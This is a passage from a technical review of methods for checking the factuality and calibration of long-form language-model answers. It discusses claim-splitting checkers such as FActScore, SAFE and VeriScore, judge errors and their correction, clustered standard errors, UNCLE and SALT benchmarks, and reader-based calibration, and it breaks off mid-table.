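Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set out much of this procedure in *FActScore*. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. A language model listed the claims in each biography, human annotators revised the list, and other annotators checked each claim against Wikipedia. The FActScore is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%, and about 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

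Marking a biography by hand cost about $4, so the researchers also built an automatic checker, which retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a judge model about each claim. For each of the three systems, the best variant's estimate of the share of true claims was within 2 percentage points of the human score. This compares averages, so it doesn't show that 98% of individual claims were marked correctly. Tossing a coin for each of InstructGPT's claims would give a score of about 50%, only 7.5 points from the human score of 42.5%, but about half the verdicts would be wrong. To measure calibration, the average also has to be accurate at each level of confidence.

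In 2024, Wei and colleagues extended the method beyond biographies with LongFact, a set of GPT-4-written prompts on 38 topics, and a checker called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). SAFE rewrites each claim so it makes sense on its own, removes claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question, and by default runs five Google searches for each one that remains.

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared FActScore and SAFE with their own checker, BAFE, which first checks a claim against a Wikipedia page and searches Google only if the page doesn't support it. Three people with full internet access marked the same 786 biographical claims, and their majority verdict was the reference. SAFE took 28 minutes and cost about $0.49 per answer, compared with 7 minutes and $0.07 for BAFE.

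*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) introduced VeriScore, a checker that extracts only the claims it classifies as verifiable. It uses the surrounding sentences when extracting each claim, so it needs no separate rewriting step. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, used VeriScore to compare six versions of a small model, and two of the researchers marked 300 of the claims by hand. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) reports a similar check on scientific claims.

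The table shows how often each checker agreed with people. Kappa measures how much people agreed with one another beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Checker | Claims | Agreement with people | Kappa among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Biographical | 70% | 0.77 |
| SAFE | Biographical | 84% | 0.77 |
| BAFE | Biographical | 89% | 0.77 |
| VeriScore | From a small model's answers | 84% | 0.50 |
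| VeriScore | Scientific | 69% | 0.30 |

The figures for scientific claims are low partly because these claims are hard to judge. The annotators agreed with one another only 72% of the time. They also relied mainly on the search results VeriScore had found, so even 69% may be too high.

Some newer checkers try to be more efficient. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches, and 100 seconds, to check an average answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims. VeriFastScore handles searches in batches, and *EAVer* (2026) describes a checker that groups related claims and reuses evidence.

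### Splitting can change what the model wrote

Splitting an answer into claims can remove its hedges before the claims are scored. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier studies of factuality in long answers did not examine whether the answers expressed uncertainty. *CREDENCE* (2026) lists four requirements for splitting a sentence well: each claim should make one assertion, and together the claims should cover the sentence, keep every named person or thing, and not repeat each other. Covering the sentence could include keeping its hedges, but the list doesn't mention them.

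If an answer says "I think the Suez Canal opened in 1867" and a checker extracts the claim without "I think", the mistake looks as confident as an unhedged one. If the hedge stays in, as in "The Suez Canal may have opened in 1867", a judge has to decide whether to mark the date itself or only the claim that it is possible. A checker told to ignore opinions might also discard the whole clause because "I think" sounds like an opinion. One remedy is to link each claim to its original sentence, so that another model can score the wording. *ElementCheck* (2026) makes such links with GPT-5.1, though for fact-checking rather than for scoring hedges.

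The model that splits the answer into claims can also correct a mistake by accident. If the answer gives the wrong year, 1867, and the splitter writes the correct one, 1869, the judge will accept a claim that the original model never made. To prevent this, the checker in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) copies claims word for word. But a copied claim may not make sense on its own. Nobody can check "He learned to ride as a boy" without knowing who "he" is. As a compromise, the splitter in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) puts added context in square brackets so that a reader can see which words it inferred.

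Compound sentences are harder to check. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as a martial artist. A checker can confirm both the victory and the reputation without establishing that one strengthened the other. Hedges add to the difficulty. In "He probably resigned because he was ill", the model may be unsure only of the reason, but a splitter could attach "probably" to the resignation as well.

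Splitting an answer too finely also causes problems. SAFE turned one statement about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, including that Longwood House is a place. Any hedge in the original statement would count four times. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites research in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the splitting method. Results can also vary between runs of the same method. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

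Splitting claims more finely doesn't reliably help the judge either. In *MiniCheck* (2024), dividing each claim into two to four smaller ones made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy at checking them and had mixed effects on specialised models. In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have a judge rate each whole sentence for correctness from 0 to 10 instead of splitting it.

Filtering out opinions and other uncheckable text is also imperfect. When Song and colleagues asked people whether VeriScore's or SAFE's list of claims had less uncheckable content, people chose VeriScore's 93% of the time. But in the later audit, both annotators judged that 24 of VeriScore's 300 claims were not claims. In one answer, the checker had extracted bare song titles and marked them as supported.

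### When the evidence is silent

Most of these checkers give a claim the same label whether they find evidence against it or only fail to find evidence for it. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted fewer than 3% and left about 42% undecided. Because contradicted claims were so rare, VeriScore groups them with the undecided ones as "unsupported".

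That is reasonable for measuring how much of an answer has support. For calibration, it counts the claim about de Lesseps learning to ride as an error, even though the claim may be true. The sample paragraph then has an accuracy of four out of six, or 67%. Leaving out the undecided claim raises the accuracy to 80%.

The choice of source affects how often true claims are marked false. Zhao and colleagues describe a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly said Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore rejected the claim because Flaherty's Wikipedia page didn't mention it, although the film's page did. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, measured accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote long answers. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims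 that the web results had supported.

*FactAlign* (2024) reports that replacing Google with Wikipedia in SAFE made very little difference. Its evidence is that the two versions' counts correlated at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims. But the counts could correlate this closely even if one version accepted far fewer claims than the other.

Missing evidence is a particular problem when studying hedges, because hedging is most warranted for claims about obscure people and minor details, which are also the least documented. If a checker marks true but undocumented details as false, a model whose "probably" claims are true 70% of the time will look overconfident. Excluding claims that the checker can't verify or refute avoids this error, but the result then describes only the better-documented claims.

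### Judges that share the model's mistakes

A judge model may have learned the same misconceptions as the model it marks. When Min and colleagues used ChatGPT as a judge without giving it any Wikipedia passages, it rated as true 90% of the claims in biographies it had written, while people had found support for only 58%. For biographies by InstructGPT, a related model, the figures were 82% and 42.5%. When given Wikipedia passages, the judge rated 65% of ChatGPT's claims and 48% of InstructGPT's as true.

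Without passages, the judge rated PerplexityAI, a system that used web search, at 75%, close to the human figure of 71.5%. This fits the idea that the judge tended to miss errors it would have made itself. However, it may also have rejected some unfamiliar true claims from PerplexityAI, which would have offset the false ones it accepted.

Evidence reduces this problem only if the judge uses it. EAVer's judge uses its confidence to decide whether to search for evidence about a claim or label it directly. This saves searches, but if the judge is confident but wrong, it may never check the claim against a source.

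A judge that makes the same mistakes as the model can completely hide the model's overconfidence. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 claims, of which 70 are true. If the judge accepts all 70 true claims and also 20 of the 30 false ones, it marks 90 claims true, and the model appears perfectly calibrated.

### How marking errors distort calibration

Let a be the share of true claims that the judge rejects, and b the share of false claims that it accepts. If a group of claims has a true accuracy of p, then

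measured accuracy = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

The first term represents the true claims that the judge accepts, and the second represents the false claims it accepts. The table shows the effect for a perfectly calibrated model when a = 0.1 and b = 0.2.

| Stated confidence and true accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 10% | 27% |

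The model appears overconfident at confidence levels above 67% and underconfident below that. If half its claims have 90% confidence and half have 50%, its measured ECE is 0.06, although its true ECE is zero.

A checker that marks claims false when it finds no evidence for them will reject many true claims and perhaps accept few false ones. If it rejects 30% of true claims and accepts 3% of false ones, claims that are right 90% of the time will appear to be right only 63% of the time. A perfectly calibrated model that expresses 90% confidence in such claims would then seem overconfident by 27 points. A large gap between confidence and measured accuracy on long answers is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence unless the researchers have also measured the checker's errors.

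Marking errors distort discrimination too. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, work out the effect on AUROC when a set has equal numbers of right and wrong items. If a share e of the verdicts is wrong at random and the true AUROC is A, the measured value moves towards 0.5:

measured AUROC ≈ A − e(2A − 1), for A of at least 0.5

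With 10% of verdicts wrong, a perfect AUROC of 1 appears as 0.90, and 0.81 appears as about 0.75. Better models' scores therefore drop more, which makes differences between the models harder to see. If the errors fall on the claims that affect the ranking most, the AUROC can change by up to twice the error rate, or 0.20 here. Errors that a judge shares with the model can also raise the AUROC, because the judge marks some of the model's confident mistakes as true.

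### Correcting the results with a hand-checked sample

If researchers know a and b, they can reverse the calculation:

p = (measured accuracy − b) / (1 − a − b)

For the claims that appeared 83% accurate, this gives (0.83 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.90. For those that appeared 55% accurate, it gives 0.50.

To estimate a and b, people mark a sample of claims as true or false without seeing the judge's verdicts. Suppose they find 100 true claims, of which the judge rejected 10, and 100 false claims, of which it accepted 20. These counts give a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, but another sample would give slightly different values. With a sample this small, the corrected accuracy would typically be off by about 4 points, not much less than the 5- and 7-point errors that the correction removes. Halving that uncertainty takes about four times as many hand-checked claims.

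The correction also assumes that a and b are the same at every level of confidence. They probably aren't, since hedged claims about obscure details are more likely to lack evidence. Hand-checking a separate sample at each level is safer but takes more work.

Researchers can instead sample claims by verdict, as Amatya and colleagues did by choosing equal numbers that VeriScore had accepted and rejected. Among the claims on which their two annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If these rates held for a set of claims of which VeriScore accepted half, the corrected accuracy would be 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.66, not 0.50. The same rates wouldn't apply to a group in which nearly all the claims are true, because a larger share of the rejections would be mistakes.

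People also make errors when they check claims by hand. The two annotators in this audit agreed on 78% of the claims, so a correction based on one person's marks could replace the judge's errors with that person's.

### Tasks with one known answer

Another approach is to choose questions whose answers are known in advance. In UNCLE, a test by Yang and colleagues, the model writes a paragraph that covers specific points, such as a film's director, release date and running time. The answer key comes from Wikidata, a public database of facts. GPT-4o finds the hedges and compares the other answers with the key, but it doesn't have to search for evidence or choose which claims to check.

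Amit and colleagues use a program instead of a judge. Their test, SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), uses computer-generated tasks that each have exactly one correct long answer. The program compares each item in a model's answer, such as a number in a matrix, with the correct item in the same position. The main results cover six tasks: two kinds of matrix product, predicting a program's output, logical deduction, listing all the words of one category in a passage, and converting a DNA sequence into its complement.

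In tests of more than 50 models on over 50,000 items, confidence estimates based on token probabilities did better than stated confidence on both calibration and discrimination. But even the token-based estimates were poor at finding individual mistakes. Within a single answer, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7 for individual items. Across answers, confidence separated right from wrong better for whole lines, such as matrix rows, than for single items.

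In SALT, models trained to reason were much more accurate and had a lower ECE than similar models without such training, but their AUROC was typically about 5% lower. In statistical tests, their higher accuracy accounted for the better calibration, and reasoning had no clear further benefit.

If a model leaves out one item near the start, every later item moves to the wrong position, and SALT's exact marking may mark them all as errors. When the researchers realigned the answers to allow for gaps, measured accuracy rose. They kept the strict version for their main results because a correct number in the wrong place in a matrix is still a mistake. Strict marking makes less sense for a list of words, where a reader might care only whether the right words are there.

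The larger drawback is that these tasks leave out much of what makes ordinary long answers difficult. A model writing a biography can skip details it is unsure of, hedge others and recall facts that few sources mention. On SALT, it has to produce every item in a fixed format, and its mistakes come mostly from calculating, copying or losing its place.

This difference can change the findings. In the DNA task, introducing errors earlier in an answer made the next item less likely to be correct. Zhao and colleagues made the first sentence false in biographies written by GPT-4o, then let the model continue. The later sentences were 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% when the first sentence was left unchanged.

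Results about confidence may not carry over from one test to another either. Amit and colleagues ranked token-based confidence measures by how well they worked on SALT and two other tests. The SALT rankings agreed fairly well with those on AIME, a mathematics competition, but only weakly with those on MMLU-Pro.

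## How is calibration computed over a long answer?

After marking the claims in a long answer, researchers still have to decide what counts as one item, how to combine items from different answers, and how to compare models whose answers include different facts.

### Claim, sentence, whole answer or final answer

In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compare calibration measured on individual claims with calibration measured on whole answers. For individual claims, it is measured the same way as for short answers. For a whole answer, a single confidence score, such as the average confidence across its claims, is compared with the share of those claims that are true.

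Averaging confidence and accuracy over a whole answer can hide large calibration errors. Suppose a model writes a biography with ten claims. It states 90% confidence in five of them and gets two right, and it states 50% confidence in the other five and gets all of them right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the biography as a whole looks perfectly calibrated, even though the ECE over its claims is 0.5.

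Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that models generally scored worse on claims than on whole answers, and argue that researchers should measure claims. The advice is sensible, but part of the difference is arithmetic. If every answer counts equally, the Brier score for whole answers can't be higher than the score for claims, because the square of the average gap between confidence and correctness can't exceed the average of the squared gaps. When Llama 3 8B rated its own biographies, its Brier score was 0.290 over claims and 0.117 over answers. Its ECE hardly changed (0.268 over claims and 0.257 over answers), probably because the model was overconfident almost everywhere, so few errors cancelled out.

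A model can also give a single confidence rating for a whole answer. In tests of three small models on three sets of questions, averaging a model's ratings of its individual claims gave a lower ECE than the single rating in seven of nine comparisons.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues chose the sentence as the unit for *LOVEC* because this avoids splitting sentences into claims and people find the ratings easy to read. The drawback is that when a sentence contains several claims, a single low rating doesn't show the reader which one to check.

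For a calculation, the final answer may be all that matters, so the researcher compares only that answer with a key, even if the working runs to thousands of words. This takes little work and avoids most of the errors of marking claims. However, it counts an answer with faulty steps and a correct result as right, and it can't be used for text such as a biography, which has no final answer.

### Which claims a hedge covers

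When calibration is computed claim by claim, researchers have to decide which claims each hedge applies to. In "De Lesseps, who I think was born in 1805, led the building of the Suez Canal", the hedge applies only to the year. In "I am 70% sure that he was born in Versailles in 1805", the percentage applies to the place and the year together.

Each part of that pair must be at least as likely as the whole. Suppose the model states 70% confidence in such pairs and gets both parts right 70% of the time. If its errors about places and years are independent and equally common, it is right about each part 84% of the time (0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 0.70). A researcher who assigns 70% confidence to each part will then find the model underconfident by 14 points, even though its original statements were calibrated. Treating the pair as one claim avoids this error.

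A biography might also end with "Some of these details may be wrong." This caveat applies to every claim but doesn't indicate how much to doubt any of them. Lowering the confidence of every claim by the same amount may improve calibration, but it can't help a reader tell which claims in that biography are right.

### Answers that are partly right

A single confidence number is ambiguous if an answer can be partly right. As Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, "70%" could mean a 70% chance that the whole answer is correct, or certainty that the answer is 70% correct.

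The researchers remove the ambiguity by representing the model's confidence as a probability for each score the answer could deserve. The scores usually run from 0 to 5 and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The researchers estimate these probabilities by having the model grade its own answer several times, or by sampling more answers and measuring how similar each one is to the original. For three of their four tasks, GPT-4 assigns the actual scores. Its grades can reflect relevance and helpfulness as well as facts, so a score of 0.6 doesn't necessarily mean that 60% of the claims are true.

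Their calibration measure is called ECE-M:

ECE-M = Σ Pr(Y = s) · ECE(s)

Here Y is the actual score, and ECE(s) is the ordinary calibration error for the statement "this answer has score s". Suppose half of a model's answers score 1 and half score 0.6. If the model assigns each of those scores a 50% probability for every answer, its ECE-M is zero. If it instead assigns 100% probability to a score of 0.8 every time, it matches the average score but gives no probability to either score that occurs, so its ECE-M is 0.5.

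The measure can make useless confidence look respectable. One method, which used the probabilities of the words in an answer, typically put its confidence on the lowest score. On one set of factual questions, its ECE-M was 0.28, slightly better than the 0.29 for repeated self-grading. This can happen when the actual scores are widely spread, because ruling out a score that occurs a sixth of the time is an error of only a sixth. If all six scores were equally common, always predicting 0 would give an ECE-M of

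5 × (1/6)² + (1/6) × (5/6) ≈ 0.28

Huang and colleagues therefore also report the correlation between predicted and actual scores, which was 0.01 for the word-probability method and 0.16 for self-grading.

On the same questions, GPT-3.5 gave the best answers of the five models tested but had the highest ECE-M. Agreement among repeated answers gave a lower ECE-M than self-grading (0.18 against 0.29). For summaries of news articles, agreement did much worse than self-grading (0.65 against 0.15), perhaps because two good summaries can differ greatly.

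### Combining claims from many answers

Pooling the claims from all answers gives long answers more weight. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every claim, and gets nine of ten claims right in one answer and 20 of 40 right in another. Pooling the 50 claims gives an accuracy of 58%, so the model is overconfident by 32 points. Averaging the two answers' accuracies gives 70%, so the model is overconfident by 20 points.

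The pooled figure describes a claim picked at random from everything the model wrote, while the average across answers describes a typical answer. A researcher can give answers equal weight in an ECE or a Brier score by dividing each claim's weight by the number of claims in its answer.

Pooling affects discrimination too. Suppose a model writes a biography of a famous engineer, gives every claim 90% confidence, and gets 18 of 20 right. It then writes one of an obscure engineer, gives every claim 30% confidence, and gets 6 of 20 right. Over the 40 claims, its AUROC is 0.81. Within each biography it is 0.5, because all the claims have the same confidence. The confidence scores distinguish the more accurate biography but not the correct claims within each one, so both figures are worth reporting, as Amit and colleagues did for their computer-generated tasks.

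### Claims that go wrong together

Claims in the same answer are not independent. If a model writing a biography confuses two people with the same name, most of its claims will be wrong. A large number of claims from one answer can therefore provide much less evidence about calibration than the same number of independent claims.

Survey researchers measure this loss with the design effect, a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, also cites:

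design effect = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

where n̄ is the average number of claims per answer and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same answer. With 100 answers of 20 claims each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 19 = 4.8. The 2,000 claims are then worth about 2,000 / 4.8 = 417 independent ones. If 70% of them are true, the standard error of that figure is 2.2 percentage points instead of 1.0.

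Making the answers longer adds little information. With 40 claims in each of the 100 answers, the 4,000 claims provide as much information as about 455 independent ones, and no answer length could raise that number above 500. Collecting 200 answers of 20 claims instead would raise it to 833.

The correlation that matters for calibration is between the claims' gaps, where a gap is the difference between a claim's confidence and its outcome. If a model has little information about a person and lowers its confidence throughout the answer to match, its claims may still tend to be wrong together, but the gaps will be less correlated.

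In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives a standard error for grouped questions that doesn't require an estimate of ρ. For average overconfidence, let d be a claim's confidence minus its outcome, d̄ the average of d over all n claims, and write the formula as

SE = (1/n) · √( Σ over answers [ Σ over claims (d − d̄) ]² )

The inner sum adds the deviations within one answer, and the total is then squared. Deviations that mostly have the same sign produce a large total and a large standard error, while unrelated deviations tend to cancel.

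### Resampling by answer

ECE and AUROC have no equally simple formula, so researchers can use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. They need to draw whole answers:

1. Keep each answer together with all its claims, confidences and verdicts.
2. Draw 100 answers at random from the 100 available, allowing repeats. If an answer comes up twice, count all its claims twice.
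3. Compute the ECE, Brier score or AUROC from the claims in the new sample.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two models on the same questions, the researcher resamples the questions, scores both models' answers to each sample, and records the difference. Resampling individual claims instead would treat claims from the same answer as independent and usually make the uncertainty range too narrow.

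Even clustered standard errors, the correct procedure, are unreliable with few answers. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of at least about 50 groups, where each answer is a group. With only 11 to 20 groups, tests designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. For small samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model in which each group has its own accuracy, varying around an overall value.

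Correlation between claims in the same answer also increases the upward bias of ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 2,000 claims, each with a 60% chance of being right, and states confidences very close to 60%. The researcher sorts the claims by confidence into ten bins of equal size. If the claims are independent, the measured ECE averages about 0.03. If the model keeps the same confidence throughout each 20-claim answer and the correlation is 0.2, each bin holds ten whole answers and the average rises to about 0.06. The bootstrap doesn't remove this bias, because every resample adds more noise.

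### Models choose what to write

Two models that write about the same person may include different facts, and safe claims can improve a model's score without helping the reader. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of ten specific claims and gets six right. Its ECE is 0.30 and its AUROC is 0.5. It then adds 20 vague claims, such as that the person influenced others in the field, with 95% confidence in each, and the checker accepts them all. The ECE, computed by grouping claims with the same stated confidence, falls to 0.13, and the AUROC rises to 0.88. Both scores improve even though four of the ten specific claims are still wrong and the model's confidence still doesn't show which ones.

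Zhang, Yang and colleagues found signs of such padding. They divided long answers into five parts and measured how often the claims in each part reappeared when the model answered again. Claims in the middle reappeared least often. The researchers suggest that models tend to begin and end with general statements, which recur across answers, and put specific details in between. When the models assessed their own claims instead, confidence fell from the start of the answer to the end.

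### Prescribing the points

In UNCLE, the test with an answer key from Wikidata, Yang and colleagues control the content of each answer by listing the points the model must cover. The test has 3,932 long-form questions about 1,066 people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases.

The researchers first test what the model knows by asking it a short question about each point five times. If all five replies are wrong, they classify the point as unknown. They then ask the model for a paragraph covering all the points and tell it to express uncertainty about anything it is unsure of. GPT-4o labels each point as correct, incorrect or uncertain. In a check of 100 examples, its labels for long answers had an error rate of 5%.

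The results form a confusion matrix. Here is an invented example with 100 points:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 60 | 6 | 4 | 70 |
| Unknown | 3 | 18 | 9 | 30 |

Yang and colleagues calculate five measures from it:

| Measure | What it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Share of the points stated without a hedge that are correct | 63/87 = 72% |
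| Uncertain accuracy | Share of the hedged points that are unknown | 9/13 = 69% |
| Known to correct rate | Share of the known points that the model states correctly | 60/70 = 86% |
| Unknown to uncertain rate | Share of the unknown points that the model hedges | 9/30 = 30% |
| Expression accuracy | Share of all points that are known and correct, or unknown and hedged | 69/100 = 69% |

They don't use ECE or AUROC, because UNCLE records only whether a hedge is present and not how strong it is.

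The ten models tested, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, are now old. In long answers, none hedged more than 6% of the points outside its knowledge. GPT-4 had the highest rate, but its hedges were no more useful to readers than random ones. The reported rates imply that about 15% of its points were outside its knowledge, and 14% of its hedges fell on those points. Llama 3 70B hedged less than 1% of the points outside its knowledge but placed its hedges better. Such points made up about 23% of its total and received 40% of its hedges.

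The models didn't hedge much more on the short questions than in paragraphs. Eight of the ten hedged a larger share of unknown points, but again none hedged more than 6% of them.

Yang and colleagues also tried to teach two small models to hedge. Following earlier work, they made training examples by splitting long answers into claims, checking the claims, and writing two new versions of each answer. The preferred version stated true claims flatly and hedged false ones, while the rejected version did the reverse. They trained the models to imitate the preferred versions and then to favour them over the rejected ones. The table shows the effect on Llama 3 8B's long answers.

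| | Unknown points hedged | Known points stated correctly | Expression accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to hedge | 1.1% | 81.6% | 50.7% |
| Instruction and ten examples | 12.5% | 75.8% | 51.5% |
| Training on short answers | 13.4% | 73.7% | 50.5% |
| Training on a mixture | 34.2% | 65.7% | 53.6% |
| Training on long answers | 40.7% | 57.6% | 51.1% |

Training on long answers made the model hedge far more of what it didn't know, but it lost almost as many correct statements as it gained appropriate hedges. The hedges became more informative, with 60% of them on unknown points compared with 41% before. Hedging explains only part of the loss in correct statements, because the reported rates imply that the share of known points the model got wrong also rose, from about 17% to 25%.

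Training on long answers also helped with short questions, raising expression accuracy from 55.8% to 65.0%, but training on short answers helped much less with long ones. Worked examples could make the model far too cautious on short questions. With one set of examples, it hedged 92% of the points it didn't know but correctly stated only 14% of the points it knew.

UNCLE counts a point as known if the model gets it right in at least one of five replies, so a point that the model gets right only 20% of the time has a 67% chance of counting as known. If the model then sensibly hedges that point, UNCLE counts the hedge as a mistake. UNCLE also prescribes the points an answer must cover, so a model can't leave out what it doesn't know, even though leaving it out is often best in ordinary writing.

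### Rating the same text

Another remedy is to have every model rate the same answer. In what Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call iterative tagging, a model reads a fixed answer one sentence at a time and rates each sentence from 0 to 10. It can see the earlier sentences and their ratings.

All the models then rate the same sentences, with the same verdicts, so the uncertainty term of the Brier score is identical for all of them. Any difference in their scores must come from calibration or discrimination, and a model can't improve its score by writing safe sentences.

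Measured calibration can differ considerably depending on whether a model rates fixed text or its own sentences as it writes them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3 8B by rewarding accurate ratings. On biographies, its ECE-M was 0.04 for fixed text and 0.11 for its own sentences. The rank correlation between its ratings and correctness was slightly higher for its own sentences, at 0.69 compared with 0.65. A version trained in another way had a similar ECE-M in both settings.

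Rating a fixed text measures how well a model judges what it reads. It doesn't show whether the model would hedge in the right places when writing, or what it would leave out.

### What measurements of claims show

Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested seven open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on biographies, LongFact questions, and subjects from real users' conversations. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google results. For each claim, the researchers compared the model's own rating from 0 to 10 with agreement, which is the share of the model's additional answers that supported the claim. The table shows the smallest and largest values across the seven models.

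| | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement | AUROC, stated | AUROC, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.11–0.45 | 0.10–0.14 | 0.64–0.73 | 0.80–0.84 |
| LongFact | 0.02–0.10 | 0.06–0.09 | 0.63–0.77 | 0.74–0.82 |
| Users' subjects | 0.04–0.20 | 0.09–0.13 | 0.68–0.81 | 0.78–0.83 |

Stated ratings could be badly overconfident on biographies, especially in the smaller models. But on the other two sets, they had a lower ECE than agreement in 12 of 14 comparisons. Agreement usually separated true claims from false ones better, with a higher AUROC in 17 of 21 comparisons across all three sets. Choosing a signal by ECE alone would therefore often mean picking the less informative one, as it can on short questions.

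The researchers conclude that even agreement is poorly calibrated, because its ECE is around 0.10 and a well-calibrated model's should be close to 0.01. That standard is probably too strict for long answers, since errors in marking the claims can produce a substantial ECE on their own.

How to treat omissions matters more in long answers than in short ones. Suppose 8 of 20 additional biographies support a claim, 1 contradicts it and 11 don't mention it. Counting only support gives a confidence of 40% (8 out of 20), while ignoring the 11 omissions gives 89% (8 out of 9). For Llama 3 8B's biographies, the first method had an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 and 0.64 for the second. A detail that the model doesn't mention again is evidently more likely to be false.

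A weighted combination of agreement and stated ratings, tuned on separate data, did better than either signal alone on the same biographies, with an ECE of 0.04 and an AUROC of 0.85.

### What measurements of final answers show

The largest test of long answers, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), scores only their conclusions. It applies four measures of confidence to the same 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions, collected from 12 open models including gpt-oss, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3. The responses' average length ranged from 286 tokens (word pieces) on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on graduate-level science questions.

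The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. They mostly gave one of a few high numbers, and for models without special training in reasoning, these numbers showed no relationship to accuracy. The gpt-oss models did slightly better on the hardest questions. Asking a model whether its answer was true and using the probability it assigned to "true" also worked poorly, because that probability was often close to 100% whether or not the answer was right.

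Another method multiplied confidences for the individual tokens. Even with 99% confidence in each of 1,000 tokens, the product is about 0.00004.

Only agreement on the final answer was well calibrated. The researchers sampled ten responses to each prompt and measured confidence as the share that reached the same conclusion. Accuracy rose with agreement across models and subjects, even when the responses contained long chains of reasoning. One summary measure, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, can be high even if the two don't match, so the stronger claim of good calibration depends on the reliability diagrams and expected calibration error (ECE) values.

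Most of the items were narrower than ordinary answers. For multiple-choice questions, the models judged each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect, so a model that rejected every option would be right 75% of the time. Nearly every model gave 57,500 responses, but to only 2,000 questions. Responses to the same question aren't independent, so error bars for a model should come from resampling questions.

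Müller and colleagues acknowledge that measuring agreement also requires a reliable way to decide whether two responses reach the same conclusion, which is easy for a number or a multiple-choice option but much harder for an essay.

For more recent frontier models, the closest evidence also concerns final answers. In Sánchez's test with many irrelevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in 118 of 123 answers, and 81% of those were correct. Only one of the other five was correct, so the lower ratings may have been informative, but they were too rare to be much use. The 123 answers came from 41 questions. If repeated answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.8, the sample would be equivalent to only about 47 independent answers.

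Studies of individual claims lag further behind current models. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and there seems to be no published measurement of claim-level calibration in long answers by current frontier models. The same paper lists confidence in claims that depend on one another as an open problem. For example, if a model uses someone's year of birth to work out their age at death, its confidence in the age should depend on its confidence in the year.

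## Can a long answer be scored by the forecasts a reader makes from it?

Scoring a long answer claim by claim requires listing the claims, judging whether each one is true and converting every hedge to a number, and each step can introduce errors. In 2024, Band and colleagues proposed a method that avoids most of this work. A person reads the model's answer and then assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model is calibrated if the probabilities people assign match how often those answers turn out to be correct.

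The proposal is based on how people use what they read. A doctor who reads a case report forms a view of what the patient probably has, rather than grading the report's sentences.

### From a paragraph to a forecast

Suppose a model has written a long answer, z, and a reader later uses it to answer a question, x. The reader function f(x, z) gives the probability that the reader assigns to each possible answer to x. The reader can be a person or a program, and a model can be calibrated for one reader but not for another.

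Band and colleagues define several strengths of calibration. The one they measure concerns only the answer that the reader thinks most likely:

P(top answer is right | reader gives it probability p) = p, for every p

Reader ECE is the ordinary ECE of these forecasts, with the probability that readers give their top answers as the confidence.

In one of the paper's examples, the trained model had to write about a classic novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel at sea. The model gave *Treasure Island* a 75% chance, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5% and some other book 5%. A reader who believes the paragraph and has to name the book will answer *Treasure Island* with 75% confidence. That is correct, so it counts as one right answer at that confidence.

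Four more of the paper's sample paragraphs give percentages for rival answers, and they can be read in the same way.

| Subject of the paragraph | Reader's top answer | Right? | Probability given to the right answer |
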